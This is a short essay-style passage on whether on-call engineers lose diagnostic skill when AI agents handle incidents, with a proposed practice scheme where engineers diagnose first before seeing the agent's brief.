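There is little direct evidence on whether relying on AI agents erodes on-call engineers' skills. Mitchell and colleagues, who are arguing a position, cite studies linking sustained AI use to weaker critical thinking and reduced vigilance. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which students with coding agents completed tasks better at first but understood the code less well. Findings from students and essay writers may not apply to on-call engineers, because experienced engineers may lose skill more slowly, or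 lose only skills they no longer need.

Google's plan still depends on people who can diagnose incidents themselves. They have to take over the incidents AI Operator can't solve, and they have to know the right answer to label a test incident. Designing safeguards may preserve some of the knowledge they need, but it gives little practice at diagnosing a failure under pressure.

The shop could keep its engineers in practice with little extra work by reversing shadow mode. In some minor daytime incidents, the agent investigates as usual, but the engineer doesn't see its brief until she has written down her own diagnosis. This also gives the team a label the agent hasn't influenced. Twice a year, each engineer could also work through a few recorded incidents without the agent, while the team notes how long she takes and how often she is right. If those results hold steady for a couple of years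 as the agent takes on more, the shop can cut back the practice. If they get worse, it should give the engineers more incidents to handle themselves, even though some of those incidents will last longer.
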